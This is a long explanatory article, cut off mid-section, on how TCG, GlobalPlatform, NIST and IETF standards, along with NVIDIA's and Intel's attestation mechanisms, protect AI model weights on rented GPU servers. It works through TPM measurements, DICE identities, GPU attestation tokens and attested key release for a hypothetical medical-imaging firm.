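# Hardware security standards and AI: what TCG, GlobalPlatform, NIST and the IETF specify, and what they leave uncovered

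## The four bodies and how they divide the work

Hardware security standards are published specifications for the parts of a computer that protect cryptographic keys, check software before it runs and prove the machine's state to other parties. Makers of processors, phones and servers have followed them for more than twenty years, and companies that run AI systems now use them to protect trained models and the data people send to those models. Four bodies write most of the public standards: the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium; GlobalPlatform, a consortium that began with smart cards; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open community that standardises internet protocols.

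Suppose a small firm has trained a model that reads X-ray images, and it rents a GPU server in someone else's data centre to run the model for hospitals. The firm's main asset is the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), since anyone who copies them has the product. The firm wants to know that the server contains genuine chips, not a software imitation of them, and that it is running the manufacturer's current firmware (the low-level code that starts and runs the chips) with the firm's own unmodified program on top. The key that decrypts the weights should go only to that machine in that state. Anyone who later updates the firmware or the program should be authorised to do so, and the update shouldn't leave the server unusable or less secure.

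Each of the four bodies covers part of hardware security. TCG specifies how a chip proves its identity and records what the machine has started. NIST publishes guidance on protecting firmware and repairing it after damage. GlobalPlatform specifies the protected area in which sensitive software runs on phones, cards and small devices. On servers, the chip makers' own designs provide that area. The IETF specifies the messages a machine uses to prove its state to whoever holds the key, and a signed format for updates.

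The protected area is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which uses hardware isolation to keep its code and data out of reach of the machine's other software, including the operating system. According to the IETF working group page *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (teep)*, a TEE offers more security than an ordinary operating system and more functionality than a secure element, the small tamper-resistant chip in a bank card. Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX are two implementations.

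A *root of trust* is a component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it can check it. Starting from this root, each layer of a machine can check the layer above. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft that TCG released for comment this summer, says that part of a machine's trustworthiness comes from design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security. The cryptographic checks therefore depend partly on people inspecting how the machine is designed and made.

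Two methods of starting a machine rely on that root. *Secure boot* refuses to run code that lacks a valid signature. *Measured boot* runs the code but first records a cryptographic hash of it, called a measurement, so that someone can check later what ran. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF as RFC 9334, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues illustrate measured boot with a small device. Start-up code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and hands over control, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting it. To prevent the bootloader from changing its own measurement, the start-up code either signs the measurement or stores it where the bootloader can't tamper with it.

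The difference matters to the X-ray firm because an old firmware version with a known vulnerability still carries the manufacturer's valid signature, so secure boot will start it unless somebody has revoked that version. Measured boot would record a hash that identifies the old version. But measured boot doesn't stop firmware from running, so it helps only if somebody reads the record and acts on it.

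### Members, approval and legal force

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) began in 2003 with 14 companies and now has more than 75 in its work groups. Its best-known specification describes the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware module that holds keys and records measurements. TCG also specified the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) for devices too small to carry a TPM. DICE gives a device a unique cryptographic identity with very little hardware.

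A member's influence over the Trusted Computing Group's specifications depends on its membership level. A vote in every work group costs $15,000 a year, and a vote in the "Solution" groups only costs $10,000. Adopters pay $7,500, or $2,500 if they have fewer than 100 employees, and can comment but not vote. Government agencies and universities can take part for free, also without a vote. Promoter members, the level above all of these, hold the board seats, and Contributors elect advisers to the board.

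Members of the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) draft a specification in a work group and decide by supermajority. TCG then opens the draft to public comment before publication, usually for about 60 days. For example, it took comments on the first part of its attestation framework from 20 May to 19 July 2025 and published the final version on 1 November. The larger TPM 2.0 Library, version 185, went through at least two rounds of comment, in the summer of 2025 and the following winter.

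TCG's specifications are voluntary, and anyone may download and implement them for free. ISO and IEC adopted the TPM 2.0 Library as an international standard in 2015, which makes it easier for a buyer to name in a contract but doesn't make it mandatory. TCG also runs paid certification programmes, open to members, for TPMs and storage devices, and publishes lists of the products that pass.

GlobalPlatform membership costs more than TCG membership. According to GlobalPlatform's *Membership Levels* (2025), a full member pays $37,000 a year and a participating member pays $30,000 for a place in one technical committee. An observer pays $15,000 and gets no vote, while the same fee at TCG buys a vote in every work group. Eleven representatives of full members make up the board. The consortium specifies secure elements and TEEs, including the programming interfaces that protected software uses.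 According to GlobalPlatform's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), 89 billion secure elements and 16 billion devices with its TEEs have shipped, by the consortium's own count.

Under GlobalPlatform's *IPR Policy & Contribution*, both members and non-members can propose new technology through the secretariat. The technical director has 30 days to review the proposal and advise the board. If the board agrees, a technical committee evaluates the proposal within three months and reports back with a recommendation. When GlobalPlatform issues a patent call on a draft specification, members have 60 days to declare any patent that an implementer would infringe. A member that declares a patent can refuse to license it or charge for a licence, but a member that deliberately hides one must license it to everybody without royalty, which gives members a fairly strong incentive to declare patents early.

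GlobalPlatform's specifications are legally voluntary, but a card maker that ignored them would have few customers. By GlobalPlatform's count, bank cards built on them account for 96% of card-present transactions. Qualified laboratories test products, and GlobalPlatform, an accredited certification body, certifies them. It also governs two evaluation schemes for connected devices: PSA Certified, which Arm and partners founded, and SESIP, whose method the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted as EN 17927. Manufacturers want the certificates partly because new rules such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them to show that their products are secure.

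Unlike either consortium, NIST has no members and is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff write the documents, publish drafts for public comment and issue the final text. For this field, NIST produces cryptographic standards, guidance, and reference implementations, which are working systems it builds with vendors to show that its guidance can work in practice.

NIST is the only one of the four bodies whose documents can bind anyone directly. The Secretary of Commerce approves its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which are mandatory for US federal agencies except in national security systems. An agency that encrypts sensitive data has to use a module validated under FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, so vendors that hope to sell to the government seek validation. NIST's Special Publications, such as SP 800-193 on protecting a platform's firmware,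 are guidance, which White House budget office policy directs agencies to follow, with some latitude in how they apply it. A private AI company that sells nothing to the government can ignore both the standards and the guidance.

NIST's cryptography still reaches that company through the other bodies. In 2024 NIST standardised ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both meant to withstand quantum computers. The Trusted Computing Group added both to version 185 of the TPM 2.0 Library in 2026. GlobalPlatform has also chosen to align with international standards for quantum-resistant cryptography rather than develop its own algorithms.

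The IETF has no membership. Anyone can take part by joining a working group's mailing list or registering for a meeting, and all participants count as volunteers. A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which a working group revises in public. The group then submits it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), and the wider community gets a last call for objections. If the IESG approves the draft, an editor turns it into a permanent, numbered RFC. The rules for this process date from 1996 and are under revision. Salz and Bradner (2026) report in *2026bis update* that in May they added to the replacement text a paragraph on the need for IESG approval of any standards action.

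IETF standards are voluntary, and not every RFC is a standard. RFC 9334 is "informational". It has the community's consensus and the IESG's approval, but it is outside the standards track and defines no format that a product could conform to. Its influence comes from other people adopting its vocabulary. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) adopts its roles almost unchanged. This is less surprising given that the four bodies are not as separate as they look on paper. Henk Birkholz of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology and Ned Smith of Intel co-wrote RFC 9334 and, with Dennis Mattoon of Microsoft, chaired the TCG group that wrote the framework. Engineers from NVIDIA and AMD also contributed.

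Three IETF working groups matter for AI hardware:

- SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things) defines a manifest, signed metadata that tells a device what an update is, whom it is for and how to install it. In mid-July 2026 the manifest specification was in its 37th draft. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* showed it, with five of the group's six other open drafts, in the RFC Editor's queue and marked "blocked".
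- TEEP (Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning) designed a protocol for installing, updating and deleting trusted applications, the programs that run inside a TEE. The group has since closed, with its work done.
- RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) deals with attestation, the signed proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. It produced RFC 9334.

### Which document covers which layer

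| Layer | Body | Document | Object protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | NIST | FIPS 140 and the standards for ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Keys and signatures at every other layer |
| Device identity and start-up record | TCG | TPM 2.0 Library, version 185; DICE specifications | The device's keys and the measurements of what it started |
| Platform firmware | NIST | SP 800-193 | The code that runs before the operating system |
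| Protected execution | GlobalPlatform | TEE specifications, such as TEE Internal Core API 1.4 (2026) | A trusted application and its data while it runs |
| Remote installation | IETF (TEEP) | RFC 9397, the TEEP architecture, and a protocol draft | A trusted application on its way into the device |
| Proof to outsiders | IETF (RATS) | RFC 9334 | The claims that one machine makes to another |
| Updates | IETF (SUIT) | SUIT manifest, draft 37 (June 2026) | An update file and the instructions for installing it |

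Model weights don't appear in the last column. Nearly all of these documents treat a model as one more file to encrypt, sign or measure, which may be good enough in many cases. The IETF's RFC 9334 does include protecting a machine-learning model among its use cases. GlobalPlatform's *TES Committee* page, which describes the group responsible for TEEs, lists the intellectual property in a large AI model as something the committee will look at, since today's isolation platforms mainly protect traditional computation and storage.

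The table also leaves out the wiring inside a GPU server and much of what is specific to data centres. Other organisations work on those, and each of them comes up again in one or more of the cases below:

- DMTF, an industry body for systems management, publishes SPDM, a protocol with which components inside a machine authenticate each other and exchange measurements.
- PCI-SIG owns the PCI Express standard for the link between a processor and its GPUs, including the encryption of that link.
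- The Open Compute Project shares designs and security requirements for data-centre hardware.
- ETSI is a European standards organisation with a background in telecommunications that now also writes requirements for AI security.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium, part of the Linux Foundation, promotes the use of TEEs and supports open-source software for them.

### Attestation roles and the two message patterns

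Most of the later cases depend on attestation, and RFC 9334 defines the roles involved. One company or machine may hold several of them. In the X-ray example, the rented server is the *attester*. It produces *evidence*, a set of signed claims about its own hardware and software. A service called the *verifier* judges that evidence for the *relying party*, the firm's key server, which then decides whether to hand over the key to the weights.

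To judge evidence, the verifier needs *reference values*, the known-good measurements to compare it against. The manufacturer supplies these for the firmware, and the firm supplies them for its own program. The verifier also needs *endorsements*, statements in which an *endorser*, typically the chip maker, vouches for things the server can't prove about itself, such as how well the hardware protects its signing key. Birkholz and colleagues define a root of trust as a component that somebody has to endorse because no evidence about it exists.

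The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. The verifier might find that the chips are genuine and the firm's program is intact, but the firmware is two versions old. It reports this in an *attestation result*. The key server, as the relying party, then decides whether the old firmware is acceptable under rules set by the firm's administrator. A different relying party could reach the opposite decision from the same result. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from the choice to trust it.

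The messages can travel along two routes. In the *passport* pattern the server collects its own proof:

1. The server sends its evidence to the verifier.
2. The verifier checks the evidence and returns a signed result to the server.
3. The server presents this result to the key server, much as a traveller shows a passport at a border.
4. The key server checks the result against its own policy and releases the key, or doesn't.

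In the *background check* pattern the key server makes the enquiry, like an employer who calls an applicant's former university:

1. The server sends its evidence straight to the key server.
2. The key server, which makes no attempt to read the evidence, forwards it to the verifier.
3. The verifier returns its result to the key server.
4. The key server applies its policy and answers the request.

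Both arrangements have the same parties and the same final decision, but a server with a passport can use it more than once. If a hospital's records system also requires proof before it sends any X-ray images, the server can present the same result, and the verifier only has to check the server once. However, the server may store the result for a while, and the result describes the machine only as it was when checked, so a relying party has to decide how old a passport it will accept.

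The two patterns also need standard formats at different points. In the passport pattern, every relying party must be able to read the results, so those need a common format, but only the server and its verifier need to understand the evidence. In a background check, the key server is the relying party and forwards the evidence without needing to read it, so the chip maker can choose the format. The evidence may still reveal details of the machine to the key server, which some operators will mind.

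The background check looks like the more natural fit for releasing a valuable key, because the relying party, which bears the risk, requests the check itself when deciding whether to release it. Either pattern can work, though, and a relying party can combine them by running a background check and returning the result to the server for use elsewhere. TCG's framework adds two more patterns, one with periodic rechecks and one with a subscription.

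Both routes depend on the verifier. The key server accepts the verifier's results because it holds the verifier's public key in a protected store, so an attacker who takes over the verifier can get any machine approved. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party could make the verifier attest to its own state first. They call the verifier's check of the signature on the evidence critical to the security of the whole system, but their architecture doesn't standardise it, so how it is done depends on each manufacturer's keys and certificates. The chip maker may even run the verifier itself, which TCG's 2026 draft lists as a separate pattern. The X-ray firm would then rely on one company both to vouch for the hardware and to assess it.

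A rented server has another weakness that none of these messages removes. Birkholz and colleagues point out that physical possession of a device makes further attacks possible, so a verifier's owner may choose to trust machines on its own premises and refuse identical ones that belong to somebody else. The X-ray firm can't do that, because its only machine is in another company's building.

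## Attesting a GPU server

Suppose the X-ray firm's rented server has Intel processors, eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that carry traffic between the GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The firm's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the data centre's software can't read. The firm's key server releases nothing until it receives proof about the start-up software, the virtual machine, every GPU and every switch. A different chip signs each proof, and TCG, Intel, DMTF, the IETF and NVIDIA each wrote part of the rules for producing and reading these proofs.

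### The TPM's record of the start-up

The server's TPM keeps its record in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only *extend* the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and a new measurement:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. If the server starts its motherboard firmware, then a bootloader, then the operating system's kernel, and their hashes are m1, m2 and m3, the register takes three values in turn:

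1. P1 = H(0 || m1)
2. P2 = H(P1 || m2)
3. P3 = H(P2 || m3)

An example with small numbers shows how the order affects the result. Let H multiply the old value by 3, add the measurement and keep the last two digits. With measurements of 12, 45 and 70, the register goes from 0 to 12, then to 81, then to 13. Swapping the bootloader (45) and the kernel (70) gives 12, 6 and 63. Plain addition would end at 27 in both cases. The verifier needs the order because code can interfere only with what starts after it. A program that ran before the kernel could have altered it without getting past its defences, which a later program would have had to do.

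The toy example also shows why a real hash function is necessary. A malicious bootloader with a measurement of 99 would leave the register at 35. Once it controlled the machine, it could extend the register with an invented measurement of 8 and reach the expected 13. With SHA-256, finding such a number would take around 2^256 attempts, so the bootloader can't undo the measurement that the firmware recorded before running it.

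A verifier can't tell from a single register value which programs ran, so the server also keeps an event log that lists each measurement. According to part two of the Trusted Computing Group's attestation framework, the log can sit in unprotected storage. The verifier recalculates the register value from the log, and if the result differs from the register, somebody has changed the log.

To get the register values to the verifier, the TPM produces a *quote*:

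1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with a hash of the selected registers, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server returns the signed quote with the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the log and compares each entry with its reference values.

Without the nonce, a server could save a quote from Monday, when its software was clean, and present it again on Tuesday after an attack. Even a fresh quote can be misleading, because the TPM doesn't inspect software and depends on the first piece of start-up code to send it an accurate measurement. The registers also record only what the server loaded, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running kernel may leave them unchanged.

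### What the processor reports about the virtual machine

The TPM on the motherboard describes the physical host, which belongs to the data centre's operator. The X-ray firm cares more about its own virtual machine, for which the processor supplies the main evidence. With TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, the processor produces signed evidence that includes a measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) lists the other fields, which include four 48-byte runtime registers that software extends much as it extends a TPM's registers, and 64 bytes for custom data such as a nonce or a public key. Another field shows whether the virtual machine is in debug mode. If it is, the host can read its private memory, so a verifier has to reject the virtual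 machine even if every measurement is correct.

A cloud provider may also give the virtual machine its own TPM. The profile by Kostal and colleagues for Microsoft's Azure cloud includes the register numbers in that TPM's quote and whether secure boot and kernel debugging were on. The firm can use this quote to check the guest's bootloader and kernel, just as the operator checks the host's.

### Keys that change with the firmware

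Chips inside the server need identities as well. DICE, TCG's scheme for devices too small for a TPM, puts the measurement into the keys themselves. Each chip begins with a unique device secret (UDS) that only its first start-up code can read. That code measures the first layer of firmware and calculates a new secret, called a compound device identifier (CDI), for that layer. Each layer then does the same for the next:

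CDI_0 = F(UDS, H(layer 0))

CDI_(n+1) = F(CDI_n, H(layer n+1))

F is a one-way function such as HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key. A layer derives a key pair from its CDI. The layer below signs a certificate containing the public key and the new layer's measurement, then erases its own secret before handing over control.

If an attacker alters layer 1, its hash changes, which changes CDI_1, the key pair and the secrets of every later layer. The altered firmware can't calculate the old CDI_1, because that requires CDI_0, which layer 0 has already erased. It does receive a working key, but the key's certificate contains the altered measurement, which a verifier with the right reference values will detect. A legitimate update changes the device's identity in the same way, so any data the device encrypted under its old keys needs a migration plan.

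The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) specifies how these certificates carry the evidence. Its central rule is that if a CDI changes, at least one field of the evidence must also change, and vice versa. Otherwise a device could present a certificate for new firmware while still using the old version's key. The draft also defines flags for abnormal states, such as debugging or recovery, and permits a layer to withhold the next layer's secret in those states.

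The draft would help the operator of a large fleet by letting a revocation list identify a firmware measurement instead of a certificate's serial number, so one entry can reject every device running a version with a known flaw. It would also help with FIPS 140, which requires keys to come from an approved random number generator. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a key the device recalculates from its firmware at each start. The Trusted Computing Group suggests generating the key once, storing it encrypted, and recalculating only the decryption key from the CDI. Altered firmware then gets the wrong decryption key and can't recover the identity.

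### One GPU, from certificate to signed result

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The rest of the GPU's identity appears to follow the DICE pattern. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the contents of its attestation results, includes a check that the "FWID" in the GPU's certificate matches the attestation report. FWID is DICE's term for a firmware digest.

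NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* gives the log of a complete run on a server like the firm's, with eight GPUs of the Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs, and four switches. Together with NVIDIA's other documents, it shows roughly the following sequence for the GPUs:

1. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU's firmware over DMTF's SPDM protocol. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a key for encrypting later messages.
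2. The verification tool generates a 32-byte nonce, and each GPU returns a signed report with its measurements.
3. The verifier checks that the GPU's certificate leads back to NVIDIA, hasn't expired and hasn't been revoked. This revocation check has a nonce of its own, so an attacker can't replay an old answer from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate.
4. It checks the report's signature and the first nonce.
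5. It fetches two *reference integrity manifests*, signed lists of the measurements to expect. One covers the driver, and the other covers the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. It checks their signatures and whether their versions match the GPU's.
6. It compares the manifests with the measurements in the report and issues a signed result.

The tool then repeats the process for the four switches with a new nonce. Finally, it checks the topology, which is how the GPUs and switches are connected. Once every check has passed, it puts the GPUs into a "ready" state, which they must be in to run programs.

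In this example, the tool runs on the server being checked and picks its own nonces. That suits a tenant who already trusts the virtual machine and wants to check the hardware around it. A remote key server would have to supply the nonce itself, or get it from a verifier it trusts. Otherwise, a compromised GPU server could replay an earlier report.

The tenant can also choose where the comparison happens. In remote mode, the evidence goes to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which according to NVIDIA runs in its own attested enclave. NRAS also collects the requester's IP address and the GPU's unique identity. Local mode compares the evidence on the server, though the local verifier still fetches its manifests from NVIDIA. In both modes, the tenant trusts NVIDIA for the chip, the certificate and the list of correct firmware. The tenant can't adjust the policy for the eight-GPU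 check, because NVIDIA ships fixed policy files with the tool.

The "driver" measurement may not cover NVIDIA's kernel module. In a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user describes loading a modified version of the module and finding that verification still passed. This is one user's account, but it's plausible because the kernel module runs on the processor, while the measurements come from the GPU, which has no obvious way to hash code in another chip's memory. If the user is right, a passing GPU report doesn't cover the kernel module, and the firm has to check it through the virtual machine's own measurements.

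### The result as an Entity Attestation Token

NVIDIA returns the result in the IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT) format, which RFC 9711 defines. An EAT is a signed set of claims about a device, such as its hardware model, debug status or location. The verifier creates the token after checking the GPU's own report, which is not itself an EAT.

For a machine with several devices, NVIDIA uses a variant called a detached bundle. One overall token records whether the attestation succeeded, and a separate token for each device contains the details. The overall token includes a digest of the detached claims, so swapping in another GPU's details would cause a mismatch. The overall token is enough for a relying party that only needs to know whether attestation succeeded, but one that wants to refuse a particular firmware version has to read the device tokens too.

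Most of those details are specific to NVIDIA. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims lists 31 items for each GPU, and 23 of them have names that start with the company's prefix. Most of the other eight come from EAT or from the web-token standard that EAT builds on. Even the standard claims can change between versions. In version 1.0, the remote service reported a successful comparison of measurements as "comparison-successful", but from version 2.0 the value is "success", so a key server that checks for the old value would reject a healthy machine.

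A single Blackwell GPU, the successor to Hopper, goes through the same process and produces the same claims, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. The documentation is partly out of date, since its list of claims still describes the architecture check as accepting only Ampere or Hopper.

### Two formats for reference values

NVIDIA uses two formats for its reference manifests. The GPU manifests follow SWID, an XML format for software identification tags that TCG adopted for reference manifests. For other chips, NVIDIA has moved to CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a more compact binary format from the IETF's attestation group. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* applies CoRIM to the NVLink 6 switch chip, three generations of ConnectX network cards and the BlueField-3 network processor, but not to GPUs. These devices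 all supply their measurements over SPDM 1.1.

The NVIDIA documentation also describes a switch system in which small security chips protect the baseboard management controller, a programmable logic chip, the processor's firmware and the NVSwitches. Each security chip reports measurements of itself and of the component it protects. Two switches share one set of reference values because they should run the same firmware, except briefly during an update. The system's processor also has a TPM, whose quote covers the bootloaders and firmware settings. A verifier must therefore handle both SPDM measurements and a TPM quote, even within one company's product.

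CoRIM makes independent verifiers easier to build. For its networking products, NVIDIA acts as endorser and supplies reference values, but lets customers write their own verifiers. With its own verifier, the X-ray firm could check its network cards without relying on an NVIDIA service for the verdict, though it would still need NVIDIA's list of good measurements.

### The encrypted link and device assignment

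The model's weights also need protection on their way to an attested GPU. By default, a confidential virtual machine blocks devices from accessing its memory, so Hopper GPUs use *bounce buffers*, areas of ordinary shared memory that hold only encrypted data. The driver encrypts the weights and copies them into the buffer. The GPU then fetches them, checks that they haven't been changed and decrypts them inside its own protected memory. This works with processors that don't support secure devices, but every transfer requires extra copying.

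PCI-SIG has two standards that remove the detour. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the traffic on the link itself. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a virtual machine accepts a device into its protected area:

1. The platform locks the configuration of the device's interface, so that the host can no longer change it.
2. The virtual machine examines the device's certificate, measurements and interface settings.
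3. If it accepts them, the device starts to run and can read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.
4. If anyone changes the locked configuration later, the interface goes into an error state and loses that access.

The lock in the first step is useful for attestation because a report shows a GPU's state at only one moment, and TDISP stops the host from reconfiguring the interface afterwards without the virtual machine detecting it. TDISP also moves work from NVIDIA's driver to a mechanism that any manufacturer can implement.

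Nertney and Mandakolathur write that both the processor and the GPU must support the two protocols, and that any PCI Express switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Blackwell GPUs support the protocols, but Hopper GPUs don't. Their paper, published in August 2025, still described direct encryption partly as a future option. In the meantime, confidential mode reduces throughput fairly little. On a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs running a large Qwen model, NVIDIA measured a loss of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the input.

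Neither PCI-SIG standard covers NVLink, which carries much of the traffic when a large model runs on eight GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that data travels between GPUs unencrypted in Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode. Blackwell encrypts this data. On the firm's H100 server, the data is safe only if the GPUs and switches are connected as expected, which the topology check verifies, and nobody attaches a probe to the connections.

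### Fourteen pieces of evidence

For the firm's server, the separate pieces of signed evidence are as follows:

- eight reports from the GPUs
- four reports from the NVSwitches
- one quote from the processor about the confidential virtual machine
- one quote from the virtual machine's TPM, if the cloud provider supplies one

That makes fourteen. The physical host's TPM produces a fifteenth, which normally goes to the operator. Network cards and the management controller could add more.

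NVIDIA and Intel differ on who combines the GPU's report with the processor's measurements. NVIDIA describes its service as verifying one bundle that contains both. Intel's documentation shows two independent verifiers, Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's service, with NVIDIA's service verifying the GPU. Intel's account is probably closer to how most installations work today, because NVIDIA's own introduction to the service describes it as checking evidence from GPUs, and none of the claims it lists for a GPU describe a processor.

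Cloud providers and open-source projects have also built combinations. Google Cloud's API has a message type for exactly eight Hopper GPUs and four switches, the only arrangement that Protected PCIe supports. Trustee, an open-source verifier that can also release keys, forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service when set up according to NVIDIA's instructions. All of these combinations depend on NVIDIA to verify its own chips.

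Fourteen valid signatures don't prove that fourteen chips sit in the same server. A dishonest operator could put a tampered GPU in the machine and forward the challenges sent to it to a genuine GPU elsewhere, which would answer them correctly. A shared nonce wouldn't help, because the distant GPU would sign that nonce too. Preventing this relay requires a link between the evidence and the channel that carries the data. On the firm's server, that link is the session between the driver and the GPU, which the firm can trust only after checking the driver through the virtual machine's evidence.

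The second part of the Trusted Computing Group's framework warns that a malicious combination of components can be an attack even when each one is attested individually. It also notes that a server finds its devices by querying every position on the bus, so a device that doesn't respond stays hidden. For a confidential virtual machine, the draft describes three ways to combine evidence about the host with evidence about the guest. In one, the first verifier evaluates its part of the evidence and passes the rest, with its findings, to a second verifier. All three assume that the verifiers already trust each other.

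NVIDIA's engineers consider this work unfinished. In a conference talk in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) named three problems they had encountered: inconsistent implementations, gaps in standards for attestation policy, and the difficulty of binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution. These problems grow as systems get larger. The Vera Rubin NVL72, from NVIDIA's newest GPU generation, makes an entire rack one trusted system, with dozens of GPUs, processors and switches to attest.

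The profile by Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, is the most direct attempt at a common attestation result. It covers the processor, the guest and the GPUs in a single token. An optional claim records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The intended rule is that a relying party should release its secrets only if every component passes and the verifier has established that they belong together.

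The May 2026 version assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, which is a problem for the X-ray firm because a model spread across eight GPUs shares data that way. The profile therefore fits a virtual machine whose GPUs work separately, but not the common case of a model too large for one GPU. Kostal and colleagues published version 02 of this early document on 19 July 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft, which means that no IETF working group had adopted it. It expires on 20 January 2027 unless they renew it.

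### Drafts and quantum-resistant signatures

Parts of the TCG layer are also unfinished. TCG released version 1.3 of the DICE Attestation Architecture for public review on 23 July 2026 as a first release candidate, with a notice against designing products based on it. The document takes its vocabulary from the finished first part of TCG's attestation framework. The second part, which gives patterns for machines with several attesters, is a release candidate dated 31 March 2026 and has the same notice. Buyers therefore don't yet have a stable TCG text to cite on combining evidence.

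Version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 Library (the "version 185" of the previous section) includes ML-DSA, which lets a TPM sign its quotes with a quantum-resistant key. An ML-DSA signature takes between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for the elliptic-curve signature ECDSA P-384. The larger size may be a problem for small chips and slow internal buses.

The new version helps TPMs already in servers only if their makers can update them, and it doesn't cover the other chips in the machine. According to NVIDIA, the security chips in its switch systems sign with ECDSA P-384. A key fused into a chip at the factory stays there for the chip's life, so a software update alone can't give a GPU with an elliptic-curve identity a quantum-resistant one. A server could therefore produce a quantum-resistant TPM quote alongside a dozen device reports that a quantum computer could forge.

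Forgery requires a working quantum computer at the time of the attack. Encrypted traffic is at risk sooner, because someone who records the key exchange and the encrypted weights on the PCI Express link today could in principle decrypt the weights years later, if the exchange uses classical Diffie-Hellman. This hardly matters for a model that the firm will replace within two years, but it matters more for patients' X-ray images, which stay sensitive for much longer.

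### Moving to another vendor's accelerator

Vendors often present this arrangement as a standard stack. One way to test this claim is to imagine the X-ray firm replacing its NVIDIA GPUs with another company's accelerators but keeping its processors and key server.

| Part | Who specifies it | What happens after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Host TPM registers and quote | TCG | Works as before |
| Virtual machine's quote | Intel | Works as before |
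| Layered device identity | TCG (DICE) | Same method if the new vendor uses it, with a new root certificate |
| Fetching measurements | DMTF (SPDM) | Same messages, with different measurements inside |
| Encrypted link and device assignment | PCI-SIG (IDE and TDISP) | Works if the new device and the processor support both |
| Reference values | SWID or CoRIM format, NVIDIA's contents | New manifests from the new vendor |
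| Result token | IETF (EAT), mostly NVIDIA's claims | Same token reader, new policy |
| Verifier for the accelerator | NVIDIA | Needs replacing |
| Links between accelerators and the topology check | NVIDIA | Need replacing |

The claim is about half right. The standards cover how messages are sent, how the chips sign them and how a program reads the result, but they leave the manufacturer to define what each measurement means and which values are good. An SPDM library can fetch measurement number 12 from any compliant device, but only the vendor can explain what that measurement covers. The forum question about NVIDIA's driver suggests that the explanation isn't always clear, even to experienced users.

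Switching vendors would mainly require changes to the verifier and the policy. The firm's engineers would have to rewrite every rule that uses one of NVIDIA's 23 claims and find an equivalent in the new vendor's results, if there is one. They would also need a new way to confirm that the accelerators belong to the same machine, since the present check is specific to NVSwitches. A firm that expects to change suppliers could reduce this work by placing its own verifier between the vendors' services and the key server to translate each vendor's result into a few claims that the firm defines. It would then have to run and secure that verifier.

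## Releasing the key to an encrypted model: NIST's 2026 reference implementation

Once the X-ray firm's key server has checked the evidence from the rented machine, it must decide whether to release the key and, if so, send it in a form that only that machine can read. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) give a worked example of this step in *Hardware-Enabled Security* (NIST IR 8320E), where they encrypt a small model and release its key to a confidential virtual machine that has attested. NIST published the report as an initial public draft on 29 May 2026 and took comments until 13 July. NIST's page for the draft still showed no final version on 24 August.

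Most of the design comes from Intel, where Knoll works. Intel (2025) says it first published the demonstration in April 2024, and the five steps in NIST's Appendix A match a tutorial by Intel (2024) almost word for word. The draft is therefore closer to a write-up of Intel's existing demonstration than to a new NIST design. Bartock and colleagues present it as only one possible solution.

### From the quote to the decrypted model

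The demonstration uses Intel's TDX for the confidential virtual machine and Intel Trust Authority, a cloud service, as the verifier. The relying party is a *key broker*, a program that checks attestation results and fetches keys for the machines that pass. A separate key management system (KMS) stores the keys. According to Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024), key stores such as HashiCorp Vault don't work directly with any attestation service, so the broker connects the two.

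Before anything runs, the model's owner encrypts the model, registers the key with the broker and attaches a release policy to it. The virtual machine then obtains the key in five steps:

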